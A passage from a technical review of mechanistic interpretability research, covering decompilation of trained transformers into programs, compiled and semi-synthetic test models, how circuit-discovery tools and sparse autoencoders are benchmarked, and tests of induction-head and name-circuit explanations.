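When the network has just written "c", line 3 selects the "a" in the original string, because that is the only position so far with "c" before it. Line 4 retrieves the "a", and the network writes it. At the separator, a special rule in line 3 selects the position after the start marker, which gives the first letter. After the final "x", line 4 retrieves only the separator. Line 5 gives no advantage to markers, so the default in line 6 applies and the network writes the end marker.

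This program uses the induction-head structure that researchers have found in real language models. Theorists had proposed this mechanism for copying without repetition before anyone extracted it from a network, so it is stronger evidence for the conjecture than a program interpreted only after extraction. Repetition causes trouble because, if "c" occurred twice, line 3 would select two positions and line 4 would average two different tokens.

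The shortest of the bracket programs solves a different problem, which is to list every token that could come next in a string with one type of bracket, nested up to four deep. This requires the current depth, but an attention layer computes averages, not counts. The program therefore averages over all positions so far and uses the start marker as a unit, because it always occurs exactly once. After `(()`, opening brackets make up 2/4 of the tokens, closing brackets 1/4 and the start marker 1/4. Opening brackets exceed closing brackets by 1/4, which equals the start marker's share, so the depth is 1. An MLP then allows another opening bracket if this difference is less than four times the start marker's share, a closing bracket if it is positive, and the end of the string if it is zero.

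Tracr uses the start marker to count in a similar way, and Weiss and colleagues' handwritten program for brackets also subtracts one fraction from another. Gradient descent here produced something close to what people had designed. Networks for maximum depths of 2 and 12 use more complicated variants that attend unequally to opening and closing brackets. These variants also gave correct answers, which fits Wen and colleagues' theorem that many attention patterns can work for brackets.

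### Which networks contained a program

Huang and colleagues tested networks on 11 algorithmic tasks and the 17 formal languages from the earlier study. They trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens and counted a network as length-generalising if it was at least 90 per cent accurate on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens.

| | Tasks with a length-generalising network | Decompiled | Tasks without one | Decompiled |
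|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The eight successful algorithmic tasks are finding the most frequent letter, finding the more common of two bits, doing the same for three interleaved strings, sorting, counting from one number to another, copying strings without repeated tokens, copying backwards, and copying strings in which tokens can repeat but pairs of neighbouring tokens cannot. The other three are copying strings with arbitrary repetition, adding binary numbers, and checking whether the number of 1s is even.

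Three of the nine decompiled languages are too easy to provide much evidence about the method. One consists only of repeated 1s, and its program is a constant. In the other two, the current token alone determines what can come next, so their programs use no attention. The remaining six, including the bracket languages, are more informative.

The results also come from favourable cases, because Huang and colleagues trained networks with 108 combinations of settings for each task and kept the network that generalised best. In a separate experiment with ten random seeds per task, only one of the ten counting networks generalised. The evidence therefore supports the claim that ordinary training can produce short programs, but not that it usually does.

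Even the learning rate can affect whether a network can be decompiled. Two one-layer counting networks with the same architecture were both perfect up to 50 tokens. The one trained at a rate of 0.0001 scored 94.8 per cent on the longest inputs, and Huang and colleagues could decompile it. The one trained at 0.001 scored zero on the longest inputs and could not be decompiled. Architecture seems to matter less than whether the network generalises. Among networks trained on the same task, a two-layer and a four-layer one sometimes both yielded programs, while sometimes only one of two similar networks did.

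### What a failed decompilation means

Huang and colleagues' own additional experiments only partly support their view that a failed decompilation is a discovery about the network.

Some of the failures result from how Huang and colleagues test the programs. A program has to reproduce the network's output on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including long inputs on which the network makes mistakes. A network might follow a simple rule up to 50 tokens and behave erratically beyond that, so no short program would match it over the whole range. To check this, they took six networks that were at least 99.4 per cent accurate on short inputs but did badly on long ones, and compared program and network only on inputs of up to 50 tokens. They could then decompile three of the six.

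The other three networks are better evidence for the claim. With linear layer normalisation, they matched their original behaviour on almost no inputs, even within the range where they had performed nearly perfectly, so they had not learned a short D-RASP program.

The five languages on which networks generalised but decompilation failed are harder to explain.

| Language | Rule |
|---|---|
| Tomita 4 | No three 0s in a row |
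| D₃ | One type of bracket, nested up to three deep |
| (aaaa)* | "a" repeated a multiple of four times |
| (abab)* | "abab" repeated any number of times |
| {0,1,2}\*02\* | The last symbol other than 2 is a 0 |

The networks for all five languages were 100 per cent accurate at every length tested, but the method failed on each because the network depended on the non-linear part of layer normalisation. Huang and colleagues argue that having to replace normalisation doesn't limit their method, since it tends to be replaceable in networks that generalise, but 5 of the 14 networks for these languages are exceptions.

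The last language in the table, flip-flop, fits the theory. The 2024 paper proves that it has no C-RASP program, so a trained transformer should not contain a short program for it. Surprisingly, the network seemed to generalise, but Huang and colleagues suspect that their test strings were too easy to expose its errors.

This explanation doesn't work for the other four. Only four of the 17 languages lack a C-RASP program, and these are almost certainly flip-flop and the three on which no network generalised, so short programs probably exist for the rest. The program for four levels of brackets would work for D₃ if its limit were changed to three. Huang and colleagues also decompiled the network for (aa)\*, which compares the current position with the start marker's to check whether the number of letters is even. A program for (aaaa)\* would only need to check for multiples of four.

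These networks may have learned something other than the short program. When Huang and colleagues kept the original layer normalisation and pruned only connections between whole components, most of the networks they couldn't decompile still needed a large share of their connections. This suggests that layer normalisation was often not the only obstacle. But decompiling into a dialect that includes normalisation as an operation, with finer pruning, might reveal short programs in some of them. Each failure also comes from a single network, and decompilation might have succeeded with another random seed.

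A failed decompilation is therefore weak evidence that a network contains no short program. Researchers could measure how often the method misses a program by trying it on networks known to contain one. Models like Gupta and colleagues' semi-synthetic ones would be suitable if someone trained them with the GPT-2 architecture and layer normalisation. Huang and colleagues don't report such a test. It would be a good use for compiled programs, because the tested networks would still have trained weights.

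### Different programs for the same task

Huang and colleagues trained ten networks on each of the eight tasks where they had succeeded, using the same settings but different random seeds. The graphs in the table show the connections left after pruning.

| Task | Generalised | Decompiled | Different graphs | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| More common bit | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
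| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Copying backwards | 8 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Generalising and being decompilable usually go together. The totals imply at least six exceptions among the 80 networks, three that generalise but are not decompilable and three that are decompilable but do not generalise. Some of these may have only narrowly missed a cut-off, since both classifications use a sharp threshold of 90 per cent.

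The last two columns support Huang and colleagues' preference for programs over circuits. Ten networks trained to find the most frequent letter had seven different graphs but all had the same program. Moving an operation to a different head or layer changes the circuit but not the program. For the more complicated copying tasks, however, different seeds led to several different programs. It is hard to tell how much these programs differ in substance, because the count includes any difference that remains after simplification.

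One clear case of different algorithms comes from a single training run. The task was to copy strings in which tokens can repeat but no pair of neighbouring tokens does. To find the right continuation, the network has to match both the current token and the one before it. At step 3,300, it used two separate selectors. One gave a high score to positions whose preceding token matched the current token, and the other compared the tokens one step further back. The scores were added, so attention went to the position where both matched.

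By the end of training, the same network used a different method. An MLP combined the current token and the two before it into a single code, with a separate entry for every possible triple, and one selector compared these codes. Further training barely changed accuracy on the longest inputs, which went from 99.8 to 99.7 per cent, but it made the network harder to read. The later program is more complicated and matches its network on 91 per cent of inputs, compared with 99 per cent for the earlier program.

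At step 1,400 of training, the network that copies strings without repeated tokens was 99.9 per cent accurate on short inputs and 81 per cent accurate on the longest, and Huang and colleagues couldn't decompile it. They could decompile only the final version, which was 99.1 per cent accurate on the longest inputs. High accuracy in the training range therefore doesn't show that a short program has formed.

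Trained networks can also solve a task differently from a human programmer. The compiled sorting network from Lindner and colleagues' compression experiment counts smaller tokens. The trained sorting network attends to numbers larger than the one it has just written, with the most weight on the smallest of them, and an MLP then picks the number that received the most attention. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the trained network writes its answer one token at a time, while the compiled one produces all positions at once. But the trained method suits its task well, and someone who looked only for the compiled program would miss it.

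## Whether test scores on compiled models predict scores on trained ones

Even if trained networks often solve a task differently from compiled ones, compiled models could still help researchers choose between tools if the tools that do well on them also do well on trained models. Most of the evidence concerns circuit discovery, the task of finding the components and connections behind a behaviour. Fully compiled models are of little use for ranking circuit discovery tools, because very different tools can all get perfect scores on them. Semi-synthetic models separate the tools better, but the ranking they produce only partly matches the ranking on language models.

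### How the tools work

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which automates ablation experiments that researchers used to do by hand. ACDC starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. At each component, it takes the incoming connections one at a time and replaces each connection's value with its value on a different input. If this moves the network's predictions away from the original ones by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the connection. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. In one test on GPT-2 Small, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

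ACDC has to run the network at least once for every connection, which is slow for large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together, using the gradient:

effect ≈ (a − a′) · ∂m/∂v

Here a is the output of the sending component on the original input, and a′ is its output on the other input. The performance measure m could be the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers, and ∂m/∂v is how quickly m changes with the receiving component's input v. The estimate assumes m changes linearly. If m is flat near the original input and drops only further away, the gradient is close to zero and the estimate misses the effect. Integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the two activations.

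A third method, subnetwork probing, trains a mask that switches off as many components as possible while keeping the model's predictions close to the original ones.

All these tools can rank connections by importance. When the true circuit is known, the usual score for the ranking is the AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

### Perfect scores on compiled models

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two compiled models, `frac_prevs` and one that reverses a list. They also tested it on two circuits that other researchers had found by hand in GPT-2 Small. One circuit predicts which of two names comes next, and the other completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. The table shows ACDC's scores with two kinds of replacement value.

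| | Values from another input | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled `frac_prevs` | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| Compiled list reversal | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| GPT-2 Small, names | 0.869 | 0.539 |
| GPT-2 Small, years | 0.853 | 0.701 |

Anyone who had used the compiled models to choose a replacement value would have chosen zeros, which did worse on GPT-2.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, traced the low scores on compiled models to the answer key. In `frac_prevs`, the second attention layer reads the positions directly from the input. The positions are 0, 1, 2, 3 whatever the letters are, so replacing them with the positions from another input changes nothing, and ACDC removes the connection. Replacing them with zeros destroys the attention pattern, so the connection must stay. Conmy and colleagues' answer key included this connection, which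 is correct when the replacement values are zeros but not when they come from another input. When the key matched the replacement method, ACDC, subnetwork probing and a gradient-based method all recovered both circuits perfectly.

The answer key may also explain part of the pattern in GPT-2. The researchers who found the name circuit replaced activations with their averages. Averages, like values from another input, preserve whatever is constant across the task. Replacing activations with zeros would also remove the mechanism that makes the model predict a name at all, which isn't in the key. Miller and colleagues conclude that a "true circuit" is undefined until one specifies the ablation.

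Their correction leaves a different problem, because scores on compiled models no longer distinguish between the three tools. Other methods also reach the ceiling on compiled models. A pruning method in *Circuit Compositions* (2024) recovered every neuron in four compiled circuits. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports an AUC of 1.0 on all four of its compiled tasks, one of which is `frac_prevs`. That test counted a part of an attention head as belonging to the circuit if it wrote anything substantial to the residual stream, so a tool that only checked which heads were active would also have scored very well.

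Gupta and colleagues object to compiled test models because a tool can exploit all the zeros in this way. They point out that compression doesn't help much, because components that are entirely zero stay zero. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) acknowledge a similar limit in *TracrBench*, a set of 121 compiled transformers. They recommend it for testing methods but not for developing them, partly because Tracr's weights differ so much from trained ones in sparsity and rank.

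*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) also found this contrast in circuits. It tested whether six published circuits preserve the model's behaviour, account for where that behaviour is located, and contain nothing unnecessary. The hard-coded circuits met these criteria, while those found in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

### Training a network to contain a known circuit

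Gupta and colleagues designed their semi-synthetic models to keep the known circuit of a compiled model but remove the zeros. They start with a compiled model and a new transformer that has random weights and usually extra attention heads. They assign each compiled head to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new network, and each compiled MLP to the MLP in that layer. The remaining components are not supposed to contribute to the task. The training method, Strict Interchange Intervention Training, combines three losses.

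1. The interchange loss makes each assigned component do its job. Training picks two inputs and one variable from the compiled model. Both networks run on the first input, but with that variable's activation taken from the second. The loss penalises any difference between their outputs.
2. The strictness loss keeps the other components out of the computation. Training replaces the activation of an unassigned component with its value on the second input, and penalises the new network if its output is no longer correct for the first.
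3. The behaviour loss penalises wrong answers when nobody intervenes.

An earlier method used only the interchange and behaviour losses. Gupta and colleagues explain what can go wrong using a network that should compute 3x + 2 and has three components, only one of which belongs to the intended circuit. Suppose that component outputs 3x + 2, the other two output x and −x, and the network adds all three. The answer is always right, and the network also passes the interchange test. With x = 1 and the first component's activation taken from x = 5, the output is 17 + 1 − 1 = 17, as it should be. But if we instead take the activation of the component that outputs x from x = 5, the answer changes from 5 to 5 + 5 − 1 = 9. The strictness loss penalises such effects from components outside the circuit.

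For 69 of the 86 models, Gupta and colleagues used a revised version that discourages backup behaviour by intervening on a random half of the unassigned components at once.

The resulting answer keys are good but not perfect. In the 16 models that Gupta and colleagues used for their main tests, disturbing a single component outside the circuit almost never changed the output. Replacing all the components outside the circuit with their averages did more damage. The 14 models that choose between categories kept between 63 and 100 per cent accuracy. The `frac_prevs` model fell to zero when answers had to be within 0.05 of the original to count as correct. About 84 per cent of its answers were within 0.25, but that is a large error for a fraction between 0 and 1. Gupta and colleagues attribute such drops partly to the severity of the intervention, which puts the network in a state it never normally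 reaches. Still, the components outside the circuit seem to matter collectively in this model, so a tool that includes some of them may not be entirely wrong.

### What the semi-synthetic models show about the tools

The table compares ACDC with four other tools on the 16 models. The middle column gives the probability that ACDC's AUC on a randomly chosen model is higher than the other tool's AUC on a separately chosen random model, with ties counted as half.

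| Compared with ACDC | Probability that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing on components | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | 0.54 | 0.028 |
| Attribution patching | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.099 |

ACDC clearly beats subnetwork probing applied to components, but this may have more to do with the units than with the method. A tool that ranks components can't leave out an unimportant connection between two important components. When subnetwork probing is applied to connections, it is nearly as good as ACDC, and the difference would not be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Gupta and colleagues also infer that integrated gradients are as good as ACDC, but a non-significant difference across 16 models can't establish that.

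Plain attribution patching may have done badly because of the training method. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in the semi-synthetic models were very small, possibly because they trained each model until it passed every intervention test. An ordinary network might not have such small gradients.

The methods ranked in the same order on the semi-synthetic models as in the main setting of Conmy and colleagues' earlier tests on language models. There, ACDC came first, subnetwork probing second and a gradient-based method close to attribution patching third on all three hand-found circuits. The two compiled models gave different orders. But the order on language models also changed when the tools optimised the task score instead of the match with the original predictions, with ACDC coming last on two of the three circuits.

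Gupta and colleagues also compared ACDC's scores on compiled and semi-synthetic versions of the same programs. At the level of connections, ACDC scored at least as high on the compiled version for all but five programs. So even when the circuit is the same, a score on compiled weights tends to be too optimistic.

### Whether semi-synthetic models behave like task-trained ones

Gupta and colleagues tested how realistic their semi-synthetic models are by running ACDC on three networks for each of 11 randomly chosen tasks: one compiled, one semi-synthetic and one task-trained. They varied ACDC's threshold, set every component that ACDC rejected to its average activation, and measured each network's accuracy at each threshold to get a curve. The curves for task-trained networks consistently correlated more strongly with those for semi-synthetic networks than with those for compiled ones. The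 table gives average correlations for five tasks, and includes networks trained without the strictness loss.

| | Correlation with task-trained networks |
|---|---|
| Compiled | 0.57 |
| Semi-synthetic | 0.80 |
| Trained without the strictness loss | 0.86 |

This supports using semi-synthetic models instead of compiled ones, but the test is fairly indirect. Accuracy tends to fall in any network as ACDC removes more of it, so we should expect some correlation. Two curves can also match even if ACDC finds the right components in one network and the wrong ones in the other. Nobody knows the true circuits of the task-trained networks, so the test can't measure whether ACDC is equally accurate on both kinds of network. The test also involves only one tool, and a ranking of tools could still differ between the two kinds.

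The networks trained without the strictness loss came closest to the task-trained ones, although they don't reliably implement the intended circuit. Gupta and colleagues consider the difference between these networks and the semi-synthetic models too small to interpret. If the difference is real, it suggests that the strictness loss makes a network implement the intended circuit more reliably but also makes it less like a task-trained one.

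### The same tools on language models

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct comparison in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They trained their own semi-synthetic model on the simplified name circuit and scored circuit-discovery tools on it and on four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

Because nobody knows the true circuits in the language models, Mueller and colleagues used a different score for them. They keep only a tool's highest-ranked connections, replace the rest with values from another input, and calculate

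f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

where m is the difference between the scores of the two competing answers. If f is 1, the circuit does as well as the whole model. They repeat this for circuits that contain between 0.1 and 100 per cent of the connections, and the final score is roughly the average distance between f and 1, so lower is better. The table shows the results for choosing between two names. Unless it says otherwise, the tools also used values from another input when they searched for circuits.

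| Tool | Semi-synthetic (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, integrated gradients (activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Attribution patching, learned constants | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 | – | – |
| Learned mask on connections | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |
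| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching, integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Attribution patching on neurons, integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Attribution patching on neurons | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
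| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The best-scoring method on the semi-synthetic model, integrated gradients on activations, is also at or near the top for all four language models. At least for attribution patching, working with connections scores higher than working with neurons on both kinds of model.

Other results don't carry over. Information flow routes, a method that looks for similar vectors instead of intervening, does as well on the semi-synthetic model as one version of integrated gradients. On Qwen, Gemma and Llama, it is about as bad as a random ranking, or worse. Exact patching, which measures the effect of each connection directly, does worse than random on the semi-synthetic model, but it is the best method on GPT-2 and one of the worst on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this instability may come from using fewer examples because the method is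 so slow. They also note that measuring connections one at a time may not accurately predict the effect of removing many together.

Seven tools have scores for all five models. Across these tools, the rank correlation between scores on the semi-synthetic model and scores on a language model is 0.47 for GPT-2, 0.62 for Llama, and 0.67 for both Qwen and Gemma. With only seven tools, correlations of this size could be due to chance. Between any two of the language models, the correlation is at least 0.93. For this task, scores on one language model therefore predict scores on another much better than scores on the semi-synthetic model do.

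However, this comparison is somewhat unfair because it changes the score as well as the network. Mueller and colleagues could separate the two effects by also calculating f for the semi-synthetic model. If the tools then ranked in the same order as on the language models, the mismatch would come from the scoring. Results on the language models also agree less when the task changes. On easy science questions, integrated gradients on activations scored 0.30 on Llama, much worse than plain attribution patching at 0.11.

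A problem with the score for language models is that it depends on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues found that the published name circuit in GPT-2 recovers 87 per cent of the model's performance with the original method, but a median of well over 100 per cent if one ablates connections instead of components. A tool can therefore do well partly because it searches with the same kind of ablation that the score uses. This probably explains some of the gap in scores between the versions of attribution patching that use average activations and values from another input.

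Mueller and colleagues did not include ACDC, so their results can't confirm ACDC's lead on the semi-synthetic models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition on the same benchmark, in which the most effective strategies combined several tools or filtered out components with unstable effects. It would be easy to check whether these strategies also help on semi-synthetic models.

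### Agents that explain circuits

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can work out what a circuit's components do once the circuit has been found. They gave an agent a circuit and examples of inputs and outputs. The agent examined each component's activations, proposed an explanation and tested it by intervening on the network, with up to three attempts per component. For `frac_prevs`, the correct explanation is that the MLP detects the letter "x" and the attention head averages the result.

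They used 84 of Gupta and colleagues' models, with 163 components in total. They then tried three of the four agents on a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers in the language model Llama 3 8B.

| Agent | Tasks identified (semi-synthetic) | Quality of component descriptions (semi-synthetic, 0 to 1) | Components explained correctly (Llama) | Partly correct (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 0.59 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
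| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 0.58 | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 0.46 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 25% | 0.25 | not tested | not tested |

Gemini identified the most tasks on the semi-synthetic models but was by far the worst on Llama. Identifying the task may be a poor measure of interpretability skill, because an agent can sometimes guess it from the examples. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent. It identified as many as their own agent did with the same language model, even though it never loaded the network for four of them. Scores for describing components didn't predict the result on Llama either, because Gemini's and Claude's were practically equal on the semi-synthetic models.

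A likely reason is that the Llama circuit included components that look important but have little causal effect, as well as heads that back each other up. Gemini often mistook a signal that correlated with the answer for a cause of it. The semi-synthetic models hardly test for this mistake, because every component the agents had to explain there was necessary to the circuit. One circuit with ten components is a small sample, and Khan and colleagues worked out the reference explanations themselves, but the difference between one and eight correct explanations is large.

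If researchers moved entirely to language models and graded agents by their agreement with published explanations, an agent could do well by remembering the publication. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that apparent agreement with human explanations can hide such problems. Khan and colleagues left out the two name-circuit models for the same reason. Compiled programs can avoid this problem because their circuits can be known but unpublished, and this advantage doesn't depend on realistic weights.

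### Synthetic data for sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, the most common form of sparse dictionary learning, are used to recover a network's variables from its activations. Compiled models are a poor test for them because every variable already has its own dimension. Gupta and colleagues also left sparse autoencoders out of their comparison, since a small network that performs one task has too few variables to show superposition.

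*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates large amounts of artificial activation data from known variables, without using a network. The variables overlap in superposition, correlate with each other and form hierarchies, as variables in language models are thought to. Autoencoders had several of the same problems on this data as on language models. For example, they can reconstruct activations well without finding good variables, and they trade off finding more of the true variables against avoiding false ones.

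Agreement about general patterns is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than agreement about which autoencoder is best. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider benchmarks based on language models too noisy to detect improvements between designs, so a close comparison of rankings may not be possible yet. They also found a new problem with one design, Matching Pursuit, which improves its reconstruction by exploiting noise from superposition, without learning the true variables. Researchers could try to test whether the same thing happens on language models.

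Known variables can also be used to check the scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses data with known variables to compare 35 trained autoencoders with deliberately damaged ones and with a perfect one built from the true variables. A useful score should rank the perfect autoencoder first and the damaged ones last. This check isn't possible for a language model, because nobody can build the perfect autoencoder for it.

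On language models, the evidence for sparse autoencoders is mixed at best. Mueller and colleagues tested several ways of locating a chosen variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Features from sparse autoencoders were generally no better than individual neurons. In Gemma, average accuracy for the answer-position variable was 51 per cent with autoencoder features and 63 per cent with neurons.

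### Whether failing the test rules a tool out

Lindner and colleagues proposed compiled models as a minimum test for interpretability methods. Gupta and colleagues make a stronger claim for semi-synthetic models. They call their benchmark a "worst-case analysis" and say tools that can't find accurate circuits in its models won't give faithful results in state-of-the-art language models.

Mueller and colleagues' results don't support this as a general rule. Only two tools, exact patching and attribution patching on neurons, did worse than a random ranking on the semi-synthetic model, and neither would have deserved rejection. Exact patching was the best tool on GPT-2. Attribution patching on neurons was mediocre for the name task, but it beat a random ranking on all four language models. On a second score, which rewards finding components that improve performance, it came second of the seven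 tools tested on Llama's multiple-choice questions. Information flow routes comfortably passed the semi-synthetic test but failed on three of the language models.

A tool can fail on a test model for reasons that wouldn't affect it on a language model. ACDC scored 0.200 on compiled list reversal because the answer key was based on a different ablation. Unusually small gradients may have hurt attribution patching. Sparse autoencoders need many variables. A method that looks for backup heads, like Gong and colleagues', would find nothing in Gupta and colleagues' models even if it worked perfectly on GPT-2, because the training discourages backups. Gupta and colleagues also left out sparse autoencoders, which is hard to reconcile with the worst-case claim because it implies that a failure on these models might not mean much.

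Khan and colleagues applied the minimum bar when they dropped Qwen from the Llama test for its poor results on the semi-synthetic models. This was reasonable, since Qwen's explanations often went beyond its own observations, which is a weakness on any network. But GPT-5.4 also scored well below Gemini on the semi-synthetic models and then did much better on Llama, so a slightly stricter bar would have wrongly excluded GPT-5.4.

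When a method fails on a compiled model, it is therefore more useful to investigate why than to reject the method. Miller and colleagues looked into ACDC's low scores on compiled models and found a problem that also affects circuits in GPT-2, where it would have been much harder to diagnose because there is no written program to consult. To make failures more informative, Gupta and colleagues suggest training each semi-synthetic model to implement many circuits at once, and fixing which subspace stores each variable as well as which head computes it. Such models could have enough variables for a fair test of sparse autoencoders, and the correct answers would still be known.

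## What changes when the training data is natural text

The semi-synthetic and task-trained networks in the previous sections each perform one task that a short program can define, whereas a language model learns from text that follows no such program. Some of what it learns still resembles a short program. The clearest cases are a circuit that continues repeated phrases and one that chooses between two names. Closer tests show that such circuits can be messier than they are usually described, and nobody knows how much of a language model consists of similar circuits.

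### What text adds to the problem

A language model uses the same weights for every task, so an attention head that copies a surname in one sentence may do something unrelated in the next. Researchers usually handle this by explaining the model only on a narrow set of inputs, as Mueller and colleagues' benchmark does with its sentences containing two names. An explanation can be correct for all of these inputs and still leave out most of what the same heads do on other text.

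The patterns in text are also mostly tendencies. After "Mrs. Durs", the next token is very likely to be "ley" if the Dursleys have come up before, but other continuations are possible. Training rewards the model for giving each one about the right probability, so many small corrections to these probabilities are worth learning. Such corrections would not help a network that computes `frac_prevs`, because every input has one right answer.

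A model trained on natural text also has no specification to check an explanation against. If an explanation of the compiled `frac_prevs` gives 1/4 where the program gives 1/3, the explanation is wrong. But if an explanation of a language model gives "ley" a probability of 0.7 and the model gives it 0.8, the difference could come from noise or from a mechanism nobody has noticed.

The size of the vocabulary is also a problem. Huang and colleagues' decompiler describes what a head attends to with a matrix that has a row and a column for every token. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so one such matrix would have about 2.5 billion entries, roughly twenty times the number of parameters in GPT-2 Small. The matrix's size doesn't matter if a rule like `key == query` can replace it, but this often wasn't possible even in their small networks. One of their copying programs also has an entry for every possible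 triple of tokens, which would mean more than 10¹⁴ entries with GPT-2's vocabulary.

### Induction heads

The induction circuit is the strongest candidate for a program inside a language model. It has the same steps as Huang and colleagues' program for copying strings without repeated tokens. A previous-token head records, at each position, which token came just before it. An induction head in a later layer uses this record to find the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Suppose the model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". When "urs" appears a second time, the induction head finds the earlier "ley", because "urs" came just before it, and predicts "ley" again.

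Induction heads form early in training in language models of every size with more than one layer, but this doesn't show that the two-step description of them is complete. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tested that description in *Causal scrubbing: results on induction heads* (2022), using a small language model with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs.

Causal scrubbing is a strict kind of ablation that replaces everything an explanation treats as unimportant with activations from an unrelated text. If the explanation is complete, the model should predict almost as well as before. Chan and colleagues measured the loss only after certain tokens where induction is especially helpful. The loss was normally 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the outputs of the model's two induction heads came from an unrelated text. They scored each explanation by how much of this 0.053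 difference it recovered.

An induction head has three inputs: the query, the key and the value. The head compares the query from the current position with the key from each earlier position, and copies the value from the positions that match. In the standard account, the query and the value come directly from the tokens, and the key comes from the previous-token head. The table shows how much of the loss difference each explanation restored, first for one input at a time and then for all three together.

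| Explanation | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 2. Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads on the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 3. Also includes the token two places back | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 4. Also includes the complete output of four first-layer heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
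| 5. Like 3, but treats three of those heads as attending only to the current token when they affect the query | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

With the standard account, the loss is still about 0.194, so it leaves out most of what the two heads contribute. The fourth explanation does best, but largely because it leaves four heads as they are without describing what they do. Chan and colleagues prefer the fifth, which is more specific and nearly as accurate. They acknowledge that their explanations are not fully specific or fully understandable to a person.

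The query is the weakest part of the standard account. Chan and colleagues suspected that the heads respond more strongly when two tokens in a row match, and including more tokens improved the explanation. This would make sense for natural text, where one token often has several possible continuations. In strings without repeated tokens, the current token is always enough to determine the continuation. When Huang and colleagues allowed tokens to repeat, but not pairs of neighbouring tokens, their network also learned to match more than one token. So the training data probably explains some of the extra complexity.

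However, the 35 per cent isn't comparable with Huang and colleagues' 90 per cent threshold. They count how often the program and the network make the same top prediction, while the 35 per cent is based on the loss, which also depends on the exact probabilities. The standard account might therefore do much better by their measure. The 35 per cent also comes from two heads in one very small model.

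Tests this strict are rare. Rousell thinks this is because they take a lot of effort and researchers have little incentive to undermine their own explanations.

### The circuit for choosing between two names

Given the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small continues with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang and colleagues traced this to a circuit of attention heads. Put simply, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to reduce attention to "John", and name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output.

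Rousell, in *A Low-Level Representation for Transformer Computation*, wrote idealised versions of this circuit and the induction circuit in a new language, TLang, and compiled both into weights. TLang is closer to trained networks than RASP is, because its variables can overlap in the residual stream and it supports rotary position embeddings, which most modern language models use. Rousell's version of the name circuit has one head for each step.

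1. The duplicate-token head attends equally to every copy of the current token, including the current token itself, and to the beginning-of-sequence token. A copy contributes 3 to a variable that marks duplicates, and the beginning-of-sequence token contributes −3.
2. The inhibition head attends to the tokens marked as duplicates and records which tokens they are.
3. The name-mover head attends to names, except those that the inhibition head has recorded, and copies what it finds to the output.

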